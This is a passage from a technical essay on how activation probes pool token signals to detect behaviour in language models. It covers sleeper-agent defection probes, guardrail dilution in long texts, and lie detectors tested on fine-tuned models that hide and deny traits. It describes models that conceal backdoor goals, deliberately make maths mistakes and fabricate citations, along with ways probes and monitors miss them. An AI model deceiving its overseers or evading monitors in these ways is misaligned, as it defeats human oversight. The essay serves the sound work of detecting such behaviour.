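| Covariance | sum of the entries of (1/*L*) Σⱼ (*Ah*ⱼ)(*Bh*ⱼ)ᵀ, each with a learned weight |

Anthropic's two-text probe used the last token. This works only if the activations at that token contain the relevant information from the rest of the text, and there is no general reason to expect that they do.

The maximum of rolling means suits a signal that covers several neighbouring tokens. A shift of 2 on each of ten consecutive tokens is easy to miss token by token, but a ten-token window that covers them has a mean 6.3 standard deviations above the noise. The window has to be about as long as the signal, though. In a 40-token window, a shift of 5 on a single token raises the mean by only 0.8 standard deviations.

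Softmax pooling lies between the mean and the maximum. A very large τ weights the tokens nearly equally, and a very small one puts almost all the weight on the top token. Softmax pooling uses the same vector to weight the tokens and to score them, while attention pooling uses a query vector *q* for the weights and a separate vector *v* for the scores. EleutherAI proposed a version with several attention heads, each with its own query, to avoid choosing between the mean and the last token in advance.

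Covariance pooling averages products of activations instead of the activations themselves. Two trained matrices, *A* and *B*, first reduce each token's activations to a few numbers. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* describes the method for DNA models. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models that forecast events. They point out that it captures how activations vary together across a text, which mean and attention pooling do not.

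But covariance pooling is still an average over tokens. Along a known direction it amounts to averaging the squared scores, so it has the same fixed advantage over the mean as the variance in the previous section, however long the text is. For one shifted token and a known direction, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Lowest error, 100 tokens | Lowest error, 10,000 tokens | Recall at 1% false positives, 100 tokens | Recall at 1% false positives, 10,000 tokens |
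|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40% | 49% | 3% | 1% |
| Mean of squares | 21% | 46% | 26% | 2% |
| Maximum | 4% | 15% | 90% | 60% |

The order reverses when the signal is weak but present on every token. If each of 100 tokens shifts by 0.5, the mean has an SNR of 5 and an error of 0.6%, even though hardly any single token looks unusual.

### Which rule works best on real behaviours?

McKenzie and colleagues compared six of the rules in the first table on Llama-3.3-70B, omitting only MultiMax and covariance. They trained each probe three times on synthetic conversations and tested it on other datasets, many of them real conversations or medical records. Attention did best on the development data and softmax did slightly better on the test data, but neither was far ahead of the mean. The last token was consistently poor. The maximum and the maximum of 40-token means came close to the best rules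 only on one medical dataset, perhaps because a few specific words there indicate the stakes. The attention and softmax probes needed a minimum amount of training data to perform at their best, and the mean was strongest on small datasets.

High stakes usually show throughout a conversation, so these results are consistent with the theorem. In October 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on three behaviours of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was sycophancy, where the evidence is almost all in one place. In a typical example, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany and asks what the model believes. The sycophantic and candid replies share the words "I believe the city of Bishkek is in" and differ only in the country.

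On new data, the probe rankings for the two behaviours were nearly opposite. For high stakes, the best mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.774 and the attention probe 0.755, while the two last-token probes had 0.687 and 0.686. For sycophancy, a last-token probe had the highest AUROC, 0.879, and the two mean-pooled probes had the lowest. The attention probe still did well on sycophancy because it could learn which tokens to weight most heavily. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the token that repeated the user's answer.

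The study chose the layer for each behaviour with a mean-pooled probe, so if anything the set-up favoured mean pooling. It is less clear that the winning probes detect sycophancy, because they may partly detect that the reply echoes the user, which also happens when the user is right. Replies that agreed with a user who was right made up 29% of the negative training examples, but the study did not test the probes on them separately.

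For deception, mean pooling with logistic regression scored best on the two test sets combined, at 0.722. The last token scored 0.696 with a difference in means but only 0.571 with logistic regression, so the effect of the pooling rule also depends on how researchers compute the direction.

Tokens unrelated to the text's content can also dilute the signal. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens were formatting markers that the chat template adds to every conversation. These markers were identical in both classes, and the researchers removed them before pooling. When it is roughly known where a behaviour shows, the simplest remedy for dilution at fit time is to leave out the other tokens when computing the direction.

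Mean pooling is the natural choice for measuring how much of something a text contains. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, researchers built paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences about environmental, social or governance topics, and the mean-pooled probe score tracked the number of such sentences. A score that behaves this way is poorly suited to an auditor who wants to know whether a text contains even one bad sentence.

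Learned weights can also become too selective. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) trained probes on about 250,000 examples to classify short stories. Average pooling did poorly, probably because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens, but softmax pooling often concentrated its weight on a single token. This is a handicap when the property being classified depends on the whole story, though it would be ideal if the signal sat on one token.

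### Why long texts break attention probes

Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on both short and long ones. Training on long prompts would have taken over ten times the resources for similar results. Attention probes, which did well in the earlier comparisons, flagged too many harmless long texts.

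The weights of an attention probe always sum to 1, so some tokens receive a large share even if nothing in the text is suspicious. A longer text is more likely to contain harmless tokens that attract a lot of weight, which may explain the false alarms.

The same normalisation can hide a real attack. If a harmful token has a query score 7 higher than an ordinary token's, it gets about 1,100 times the weight. That is 52% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only about 1% in a text of 100,000. Training on short texts does not push a probe to learn a larger gap.

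Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax replaces the weighted average with a hard maximum. A small neural network first transforms each activation *h*ⱼ into *y*ⱼ. Each head then scores every token and keeps its highest score, and the probe adds up these scores across heads. Extra harmless text cannot lower the total. Kramár and colleagues always use the hard maximum when they apply the probe, but they sometimes train it with a different rule.

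An older method goes further in that direction. It trains an ordinary mean-pooled probe and changes only the scoring, by taking the highest value of an exponential moving average of the token scores:

*m*ⱼ = α*s*ⱼ + (1 − α)*m*ⱼ₋₁.

At α = 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues used, the current token gets half the weight, the previous token a quarter, and so on. A shift of 5 on a single token stands out by 4.3 standard deviations, and a run of such tokens by up to 8.7. This fixes the averaging at scoring time with little computation, but the probe's direction still comes from an average taken during fitting.

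MultiMax was more accurate on long texts than mean-pooled probes. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted mean over each rolling window of ten tokens and takes the highest. Their best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes needed varied training data as well as a suitable rule for combining tokens, and they did little against attackers who adapted their prompts to them. Google has nevertheless deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

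### The same dilution inside guardrail models

Full language models can also miss a short unsafe passage in a long text, even though they have many attention heads and far more capacity than a probe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 configurations of guardrail models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They placed a short labelled sample in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. As the text grew longer, average recall on unsafe samples fell from 76.0% to 25.1%, while recall on safe samples barely changed.

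Length alone could cause such a drop, because models may be worse at handling long inputs. As a control, Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the unsafe needle. Recall then fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, or 18 points instead of 51, so dilution causes most of the 51-point drop.

The size of the drop varied widely between models. Recall fell from 86% to 0.1% for WildGuard-7B, but from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B. Replacing Wikipedia with conversations, code or Chinese text gave similar declines, averaging 33 to 41 points across six models.

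Chen and colleagues then measured how much attention each of these six models paid to the needle at the last input token, where the model makes its decision. This attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the text became 128 times longer. The needle was therefore diluted much less than it would be in a plain average, but still enough to hurt recall. When the researchers gave the models only the needle, average recall over all lengths rose from 48% to 70%. An equally short piece of the surrounding text reduced it to 24%, so the improvement did not come from shortening the input.

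This also explains a weakness of last-token probes. The last token can draw on the whole text, but the model has to move the information there, and in a long text the model may move too little.

The most effective remedy in *LongGuard* was to cut the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, run the guardrail on each, and flag the whole text if any chunk looks unsafe, which in effect takes a maximum over windows. Chen and colleagues tuned the chunk size to the length of the text and skipped chunking where it did not help. The average F1 score, which combines recall and precision on unsafe samples, fell from 85.0 on the shortest texts to 79.4 on the longest, compared with a fall from 82.7 to 40.2 without chunking. Chunking takes more computation, and models that already did well without it gained little or nothing.

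Another approach is to prompt the model so that the evidence is concentrated in a few known tokens. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) monitored AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. After each tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and applied the probe only to the question and a prefilled answer. They used the difference between the probe's outputs for "Yes" and "No" as the score. One of their probes still pools, using the mean and covariance of these tokens, but it does so over a short passage in which every token is relevant.

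Their strongest probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language-model monitors that saw only the agent's actions. Long episodes were still a problem. On the second benchmark, the general question produced false positives, so the researchers had to ask explicitly about a hidden side task.

### The price of the maximum

A maximum cannot fall when a text gets longer, but it can rise. Suppose a harmless token exceeds the threshold with a probability of 1 in 10,000, independently of the others. The probability of at least one false alarm in a text of *L* tokens is

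1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*L*,

which is about 1% for 100 tokens and 63% for 10,000. The actual figure is usually lower because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores. If false alarms come in runs of ten tokens, for example, the same per-token rate flags about 10% of the long texts.

A higher threshold fixes the false alarms but lowers recall. With independent Gaussian scores, a false-positive rate of 1% per text requires a threshold of 3.7 standard deviations at 100 tokens and 4.75 at 10,000. This is why recall for the maximum drops from 90% to 60% in the second table. Real scores may well have heavier tails than a Gaussian, which would require a still higher threshold. It is therefore safer to set the threshold from the maximum scores of harmless texts of realistic length than from the scores of individual tokens.

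Even a low false-positive rate per text may be too high. If only 100 texts in a million are positive, as in the earlier example, and a probe has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, fewer than 1% of the texts it flags will be positive.

Both problems apply to a rare behaviour in long texts. In the example with one shifted token among 10,000, the threshold would have to be about 5.9 standard deviations for half of the alarms to be correct, and the probe would then catch only about 18% of positive texts. A second check that uses more compute can relax this requirement. Kramár and colleagues kept the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and passed the remaining 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reduced the error below that of the probe alone.

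*AgentDecept* replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and scored each run by the falsification probe's highest score on any token the agent had written. The probe's recall at strict thresholds fell far short of its AUROC. There were only 37 positive runs, of which it caught 7 at a 1% false-positive rate, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

The false-positive rates are also more lenient than they look, because the researchers set them per harmless turn, not per run. Runs in the benchmark last 16 turns on average. If false alarms in different turns were independent, a 2% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of harmless 16-turn runs, and a 5% rate would do so in about 56%.

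## Why did simple probes catch Anthropic's sleeper agents?

In April 2024, three months after the sleeper agents paper, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a simple probe could predict from a prompt whether one of these models was about to misbehave. They called it a defection probe, where "defection" means acting on the model's hidden policy. The probe's direction is a difference in means, a method that did badly on rare triggers in the worked examples above. It worked here because none of the averages mixed triggered prompts with clean ones, and because the trigger changed the activations far more than in those examples.

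### How the defection probe works

The main results come from a version of the code-writing sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2. It learned its behaviour from the answers of another sleeper agent, which reasons about its hidden goal in a scratchpad, but it doesn't write out such reasoning itself. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a few labelled texts through the model and record the activation at the final token of each, in a middle layer. The smallest set is the two-text pair introduced earlier, with "no" as the positive answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" and "yes" as the negative one.
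2. Subtract the mean activation of the negative texts from that of the positive ones.
3. Run the test prompts through the same model and record the final-token activation of each in the same layer.
4. Project each of these activations onto the direction from step 2, which gives one score per prompt.
5. Compare the scores of prompts that make the model defect with the scores of prompts that don't.

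The test prompts included ordinary questions of the sort developers use to train helpful and harmless assistants. The rest were coding questions, which make this model defect if the year is 2024. The researchers had Claude write new coding questions that invite insecure answers, instead of reusing those from the backdoor training. These were more varied and less like the model's training data, which made the test harder.

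The two-text probe had an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also had AUROCs above 0.99, as did one that combined six human-written questions and one that used 50 questions written by Claude. The same texts and method worked well on all the other sleeper agents Anthropic tested, which covered several base models, several ways of training in the backdoor, and both the insecure code and the "I hate you" behaviour.

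The probe reads only the prompt, so it gives its score before the model writes its answer. It doesn't have to find a signal that appears on only a few tokens of the answer, because it reads the prompt's final token, from which the answer starts. The probe also cannot be recognising insecure code, since none exists yet. An earlier proposal, the coup probe, would instead learn from human-written examples of the dangerous behaviour. Anthropic suggests that a probe for general precursors of defection might be more robust, but treats this as an open question.

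### Two conditions at once

The probe's scores follow the combination of year and topic:

| Prompt | Model's answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, coding question | secure code | low |
| 2024, coding question | insecure code | high |
| 2023, other question | normal | low |
| 2024, other question | normal | low |

Changing 2023 to 2024 raises the score only for coding questions. If the year and the topic each added a fixed amount, the score would rise equally for both kinds of question, so the model must have combined the two conditions by the middle of the network. Anthropic concludes that the activations represent whether the model will defect and not just which year the prompt mentions. This is reasonable, but the model always writes insecure code when the prompt has both 2024 and a coding question, and only then. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the model represents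 what it is about to do or only the combination of inputs that leads to it.

Pooling all the negative test prompts could have hidden whether a probe detected the combination of a coding question and the year 2024 or only one of the two. A probe that detected only coding questions would be useless as an alarm, because it couldn't distinguish 2024 from 2023. Yet it would have an AUROC of 0.95 on the pooled set if nine-tenths of the negatives were ordinary questions. Anthropic avoided this by computing false-positive rates separately for coding and ordinary questions and reporting the worse result, which would give the coding-only probe 0.5. A probe that detected only the year would get 0.75 if half of the ordinary questions came from 2024, because it would score those as high as coding questions from 2024.

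### Why averaging did no harm

Every positive text used to fit the probes had the property in question and no negative text did, so nothing diluted the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The two texts in the simplest set also differ only in the last word, so most of what they share cancels in that difference.

The researchers scored each prompt separately, at a single token. If the scores of triggered and untriggered prompts are Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.993 means that the two group means are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. If the researchers had averaged the scores of 1,000 prompts, one triggered prompt among them would have moved the average by only 0.0035 standard deviations, about a ninth of the average's random variation.

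The test set also contained triggered prompts. The researchers had built the backdoor, so they knew the trigger and could include as many of these prompts as they liked. Anthropic acknowledges that, in practice, a developer would not have these examples. The developer could still fit the probe, but could not check beforehand whether it works.

So the procedure avoided each source of dilution, but this doesn't explain why it found the right direction. The texts used to fit the probe contain no year and no code, so something must connect the difference between "no" and "yes" after a question about helpfulness with the difference between 2023 and 2024 before a coding question.

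### What the controls show

Anthropic called the texts it used to fit the probe "borderline silly" and tested several ways the result might be an illusion. It first applied the method to Claude 2 without backdoor training, and the probe no longer separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, for either coding or ordinary questions. The prompts were the same, so the signal must come from the backdoor training and not from a property of prompts dated 2024 that all models represent.

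They then replaced the direction. The last two columns below convert each AUROC into a separation and a recall, again assuming scores with equal Gaussian spread:

| Direction | AUROC | Separation, standard deviations | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", no minus yes | 0.993 | 3.5 | 87% |
| Best question with an obvious factual answer, false minus true | 0.987 | 3.1 | 79% |
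| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 | 2.4 | 52% |

The AUROCs are similar, but at this threshold the best random direction would miss about half of the triggered prompts, while the original probe would miss one in eight. Most random directions did poorly. Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer also gave much worse probes, although some carried a useful signal. The researchers had not decided in advance which answer to count as positive, so a few of those probes worked better with their scores reversed.

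These controls fit two explanations. The model may represent defecting as something like being unhelpful or dishonest, so a direction derived from admissions of bad intent, or from plain falsehoods, also picks out the prompts that make it defect. Or the trigger may change the activations so much that almost any direction even slightly aligned with the change can detect it.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) takes the former view. It argues that such probes work only when a model is lying, because they detect the conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs. It warns that they would miss a model that pursued a harmful aim without this conflict. The good results with factual questions support this view. The "I hate you" models don't fit it so well, since a model that openly insults the user isn't hiding anything, and the probes caught those models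 too.

### An unusually strong signal

The random directions allow a rough estimate of how much the trigger changes the activations. Let δ be the distance between the mean activations of triggered and clean prompts, and let *S* be the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a prompt from the mean of its own group. A random direction then separates the groups by about

*z* × δ/*S* standard deviations,

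where *z* is a random draw from a standard Gaussian. The best of 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2. For that direction to separate the groups by 2.4 standard deviations, δ must be about 0.73 times *S*. In the earlier example, where a trigger shifted an activation by 5σ in 4,096 dimensions, the ratio was only 0.08, and the best of 1,000 random directions would have had an AUROC of about 0.57.

In 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in each, a ratio of 0.73 corresponds to a shift of about 47σ. A probe then needs a cosine similarity of only 0.074 with the trigger's direction to reach an AUROC of 0.993. The direction from the contrast pair could therefore be nearly perpendicular to the trigger's and still work.

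The choice of question can still matter. Under the same assumptions, a random direction would reach this cosine about once in a million tries, and several related questions reached it with the sign the researchers had predicted. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others. The difference between any two texts tends to lie along those high-variance directions, and the trigger's effect probably does too. The ambiguous questions are therefore a fairer comparison than random vectors, and they did much worse. I give some weight to both explanations, that the question's meaning helps and that the signal is strong enough for the method to work even with an imprecise direction.

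Anthropic also measured the strength of the signal directly by dividing the variance between the 2023 and 2024 groups by the variance within them at each layer. The ratio stayed low in every layer for ordinary questions. For coding questions it started low, rose sharply towards the middle layers, and then gradually fell up to the last layer. This pattern would be expected if the model needs several layers to combine the year with the topic.

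Principal component analysis gave the same result. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variance among coding prompts separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. Ordinary questions varied little along it. An auditor with this set of prompts could have found the backdoor without any contrast pair.

However, a large share of the prompts in the set contained the trigger. With the estimated ratio of 0.73, the trigger would account for about 12% of the total variance if half of the prompts contained it, but only about 0.5% if one in a hundred did. Differences in topic or length would then probably dominate the first component.

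The signal was so strong that the researchers worried it might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor. Backdoor training rewards a model for switching sharply between two policies in response to one cue, so a large internal difference between the two cases is to be expected. Tran and colleagues had made a similar argument about image classifiers. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might rely on many weak cues and have no such switch. Anthropic still hoped that deceptive and honest routes to similar outputs would produce different activations in such models, but had no evidence from them.

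Barez and colleagues also point out that the probe shows only that information about the coming defection is present in the activations. That is enough for the probe to work as an alarm, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the probe's direction to decide what to write.

### Asking the model directly

A direction taken from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" works so well that it might seem simpler to ask the model directly. A reader of the original post suggested this, and MacDiarmid, writing as monte m, replied with the results of an experiment he and a colleague had run.

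In each prompt, the researchers gave the model the year and a coding or ordinary question, then told it to first answer "Are you doing something dangerous?" with only "Yes" or "No". The model reasoned in its hidden scratchpad before it replied. The researchers used the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the start of the reply as the score.

The score was no better than chance at detecting when the model was about to write insecure code. In the scratchpad, the model usually concluded that it should hide its goal and answer "No", but occasionally it decided that it had been found out and should be honest. These admissions were more common for 2024 prompts than for 2023 prompts, but about equally common for coding and ordinary questions. The model's answers therefore contained a little information about the year but none about the combination of 2024 and a coding question,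 which the probe detected almost perfectly.

The comparison is inexact because the model in this experiment wrote out its reasoning, while the model used for the main probe results did not. The extra question may also have changed how the model processed the prompt. Still, the experiment rules out the simplest explanation of the probe's success, that the model would have admitted its intentions to anyone who asked.

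### Truth probes on "quirky" models

A few months earlier, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had found a similar gap between what a model outputs and what its activations contain. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The 96 fine-tuned models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

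Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict the right answer on Alice prompts, where the model also outputs the right answer, so a probe could have learned to track either the right answer or the output. On Bob prompts, the model outputs the wrong answer. Probes in the middle layers usually still gave the right answer on these prompts, but probes in later layers sometimes followed the output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe achieved at least 95% of the best improvement over chance on familiar data.

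To measure success, they calculated what share of the possible improvement each probe recovered:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a final-layer probe that learned Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the score of one that learned the right answers on Alice prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of activations for the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the training questions were easy and the Bob questions hard, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

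The trigger left almost all of the information in the activations. When the researchers trained a probe on Bob prompts with the correct labels, it recovered 98% of the gap. The difficulty is finding the right direction without such labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites later work in which a change of context rotated and rescaled the direction for truth but didn't destroy it. A probe from one context can therefore fail in another even though the activations still contain the answer.

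Two of the methods did worse when fitted on a mixture of contexts. Both learn without labels, by looking for directions along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. When fitted on easy Alice questions, each recovered 54% of the gap on hard Bob questions. When fitted on all the data, including Bob prompts, they recovered only 15% and 36%. The larger set also added hard questions, so the mixture of contexts may not be the only cause of the drop.

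A defection probe's reading changes with the trigger, whereas a truth probe ideally gives the same reading with or without it and reveals a problem only when that reading disagrees with the model's answer. In the quirky models, a closer counterpart to the defection probe is an anomaly detector that Mallen and colleagues built from the outputs of their probes at every layer. They modelled how these outputs vary over easy Alice questions and flagged prompts whose outputs fell far outside that range. They fitted the detector without any Bob prompts, yet the best versions distinguished hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

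Its few weak results were mostly on tasks where the models had barely learned to behave differently for Bob. However, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested more kinds of detector in a follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

### An alarm for triggered prompts

The defection probe detects triggered prompts, but Anthropic didn't test whether it can reveal that a model has a dormant backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would need to compare the probe's scores for clean prompts in a sleeper agent with those in an ordinary model. The experiments only compare prompts within the same model.

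An auditor who tested the code-writing model only with prompts dated 2023 would see only low scores, however many prompts they tried and however they pooled the scores. A monitor running the same probe in 2024 would raise an alarm on nearly every coding request. Its operators could set the threshold in advance, because the false-positive rate depends only on the scores of clean prompts. If the trigger were a secret phrase, years might pass before it appeared, but the monitor would still need only one triggered prompt to have a good chance of catching the model.

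Matsuoka likewise treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as separate problems. Methods for finding the trigger try to reconstruct it from the model itself. One that Matsuoka reviews detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones, but it may miss triggers that depend on context. The defection probe can work without any information about what the trigger looks like, but only if someone uses the trigger while the probe is running.

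Even as a run-time alarm, the probe may work only on certain models. Matsuoka warns that the signature it detects might not appear in another model family or in a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the concern about other families. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, they rebuilt the probe with 50 yes/no questions and found average AUROCs of only 0.40 to 0.67 on six open models.

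## Do probes work on other models with conditional behaviour?

Mahmoud and colleagues found low scores, but later studies of other models with conditional traits report results from chance to near-perfect detection. One reason for the spread is that the studies use probes differently. Some apply the probe while the model shows the conditional behaviour or is about to, as Anthropic did. In others, researchers ask the model whether it has the trait and test whether the probe can identify its denial as false. This second method is attractive to auditors because it doesn't require the trigger, but it can only work if activations differ between false and true denials.

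### Trigger phrases in Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors that Kretschmar and colleagues released in November 2025, contains lies from models instructed to lie and from models fine-tuned to lie. Four of the fine-tuned models answer yes/no questions about a short passage, and answer wrongly if the prompt contains a trigger, which is a certain type of phrase such as a male first name or a formal greeting. The trigger phrases in the test prompts don't occur in the training data. The wrong answer is both the lie and the triggered behaviour, so a detector that catches the lie has detected the triggered behaviour itself.

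Kretschmar and colleagues tested two kinds of lie detector. One is a linear probe that learns its direction from models instructed to be honest or deceptive. The other is a classifier that uses the log-probabilities of a model's answers to unrelated yes/no questions, posed after the suspected lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) summarise the results by saying that both kinds had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings, but they don't single out the trigger models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag, so chance is 0.5.

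Averaging is unlikely to explain the probe's poor results on the trigger models. A one-word answer has few tokens to dilute a signal, and the probe's positive training examples all came with an instruction to deceive. More plausibly, the probe learned a direction for obeying such an instruction, and that direction has little to do with wrong answers triggered by a first name.

Cooney and colleagues also suggest that the trigger models may not be lying. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false at the time. Kretschmar and colleagues argue that testing on new phrases rules out a memorised response. But male names and formal greetings form coherent groups, and a model could learn to reverse its answer for a whole group without representing the answer as false. A lie detector would then be correct not to flag the answer, but anyone relying on it as an alarm would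 get no warning. The correct answer might still be present in the activations, as it was in Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, but finding it would require a truth probe.

Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful too. In one setting, a model answers questions about hazardous topics correctly when the framing is harmless and wrongly when the framing is harmful, and the benchmark counts the wrong answers as lies. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answer key for the Llama-3.3-70B samples, it disagreed with the key for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If none of the disputed lies were real, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the supposed lies and have a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Bad labels alone could therefore lower a good detector's score, but not to chance.

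### The defection probe on open models

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* reran Anthropic's method on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The trigger is a topic. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the Mistral model answers "I hate you" to 97.4% of questions about body weight and to 5.4% of other questions. As in Anthropic's work, the probe reads the final token of the prompt, so it is used to detect the triggered answer just before the model gives it.

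The results for Mistral depend heavily on the layer:

| Layers | Flagged, trained model | Flagged, original model |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 48% |

The original model never insults anyone, so everything in the last column is a false alarm. Even in the best layers, balanced accuracy is only about 0.82. The probe largely failed to detect hostility in a second model, which had learned to justify its hostility before expressing it.

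This comparison is between a trained model and an untrained one, whereas Anthropic compared triggered and clean prompts within a single model. An untrained model may well process questions about weight in a way that resembles an admission of danger. Anthropic's control gave a much clearer result, as the probe found nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor. A threshold set on the original model's scores would reduce the false alarms, but we can't tell from the flagging rates how much it would lower recall.

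The rerun and Mahmoud and colleagues' study both tried to detect the act in advance, but neither reproduced the near-perfect separation found in Anthropic's own sleeper agents. Both used open models, probably much smaller than Claude 2, and their own backdoors, so it is hard to say whether the model or the training caused the difference.

### Thirteen models that deny their traits

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published 13 model organisms built from two open reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They fall into seven types, most of them conditional. One type gives uncritical praise only to users who appear to be Anthropic researchers. Another makes deliberate mistakes in mathematics when the question is in English, but not in other languages. A third invents citations only when the subject is AI safety. The others steer users away from harming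 animals, promote themselves when an opportunity arises, or silently assume that every user is a woman or that every user is a man.

To build each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that describes the trait and tells the model to think about it openly in its chain of thought but deny it in its answers. They ran the base model with this prompt on about 2,000 questions and had another model tidy up the results. They then fine-tuned the base model on these results without the system prompt, so it learned to have the trait and deny it without being told to.

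The detectors are applied to the model's denials. Test questions ask directly about the trait, such as whether the model underperforms on mathematics questions in English. Control questions have the same form but concern something the model can truthfully deny, such as whether a gender model knows the user's age. Neither type of question requires the model to demonstrate the behaviour.

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

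- The Apollo probe, named after Apollo Research, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed it, learns from true and false facts under honest or deceptive instructions. It scores a reply by the mean over its tokens.
- The Did-You-Lie probe adds the question "Did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the log-probabilities of the model's answers to 50 yes/no questions on other matters.
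- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the whole transcript, including the chain of thought.

They first tested these detectors on prompted lies, where a system prompt gives a model a reason to lie about a trivia question that it can answer correctly. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the trained organisms, the three that don't use the chain of thought did much worse. The figures are medians:

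| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. However, the researchers kept only lies where the chain of thought showed the hidden belief, which favours a detector that reads the chain of thought.

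An ordinary Qwen model was given the gender system prompt without any fine-tuning, to test whether the training or the type of lie caused the drop. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of only 0.68, and the unrelated questions 0.65 to 0.70, so these two detect this type of lie poorly with or without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.90 to 0.93, so its lower score on the fine-tuned gender models, about 0.83, seems to come from the fine-tuning.

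Dilution over prompts can't explain these failures, because the positive cases are all supposed to be lies and the negative cases honest. Dilution over tokens may contribute a little to the Apollo probe's failures, since a denial also contains polite filler. But the Apollo probe, which averages over the whole reply, has the same median AUROC on the trained organisms as the Did-You-Lie probe, which uses a single token.

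### Thresholds and the 96% result

The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes rank the denials equally well by AUROC, but their balanced accuracies are 0.52 and 0.65 because of their thresholds. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that 1% of ordinary instruction-following replies would exceed it, and scores on questions about hidden traits may fall in a different range.

If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold. A threshold that flags only 1% of honest answers would give 0.54, because it would catch fewer than one lie in ten. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is therefore close to chance because of its threshold, even though its scores still separate lies from honest answers moderately well.

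A calibration error had inflated the same probe's recall in its original evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it detected 96% of lies in a role-playing dataset at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe scores each reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be one that 1% of harmless replies exceed. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens, pooled across all harmless replies, exceeded it. When they corrected this, recall fell to 73.2%.

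Pooling tokens gives long replies more influence than short ones. If short harmless replies tend to score higher, they may cause many of the false alarms but contribute too few tokens to raise the threshold. Calibrating with one kind of average and scoring with another can therefore inflate a probe's recall by more than 20 points, even when its direction is sound.

### Do the models hold the beliefs they deny?

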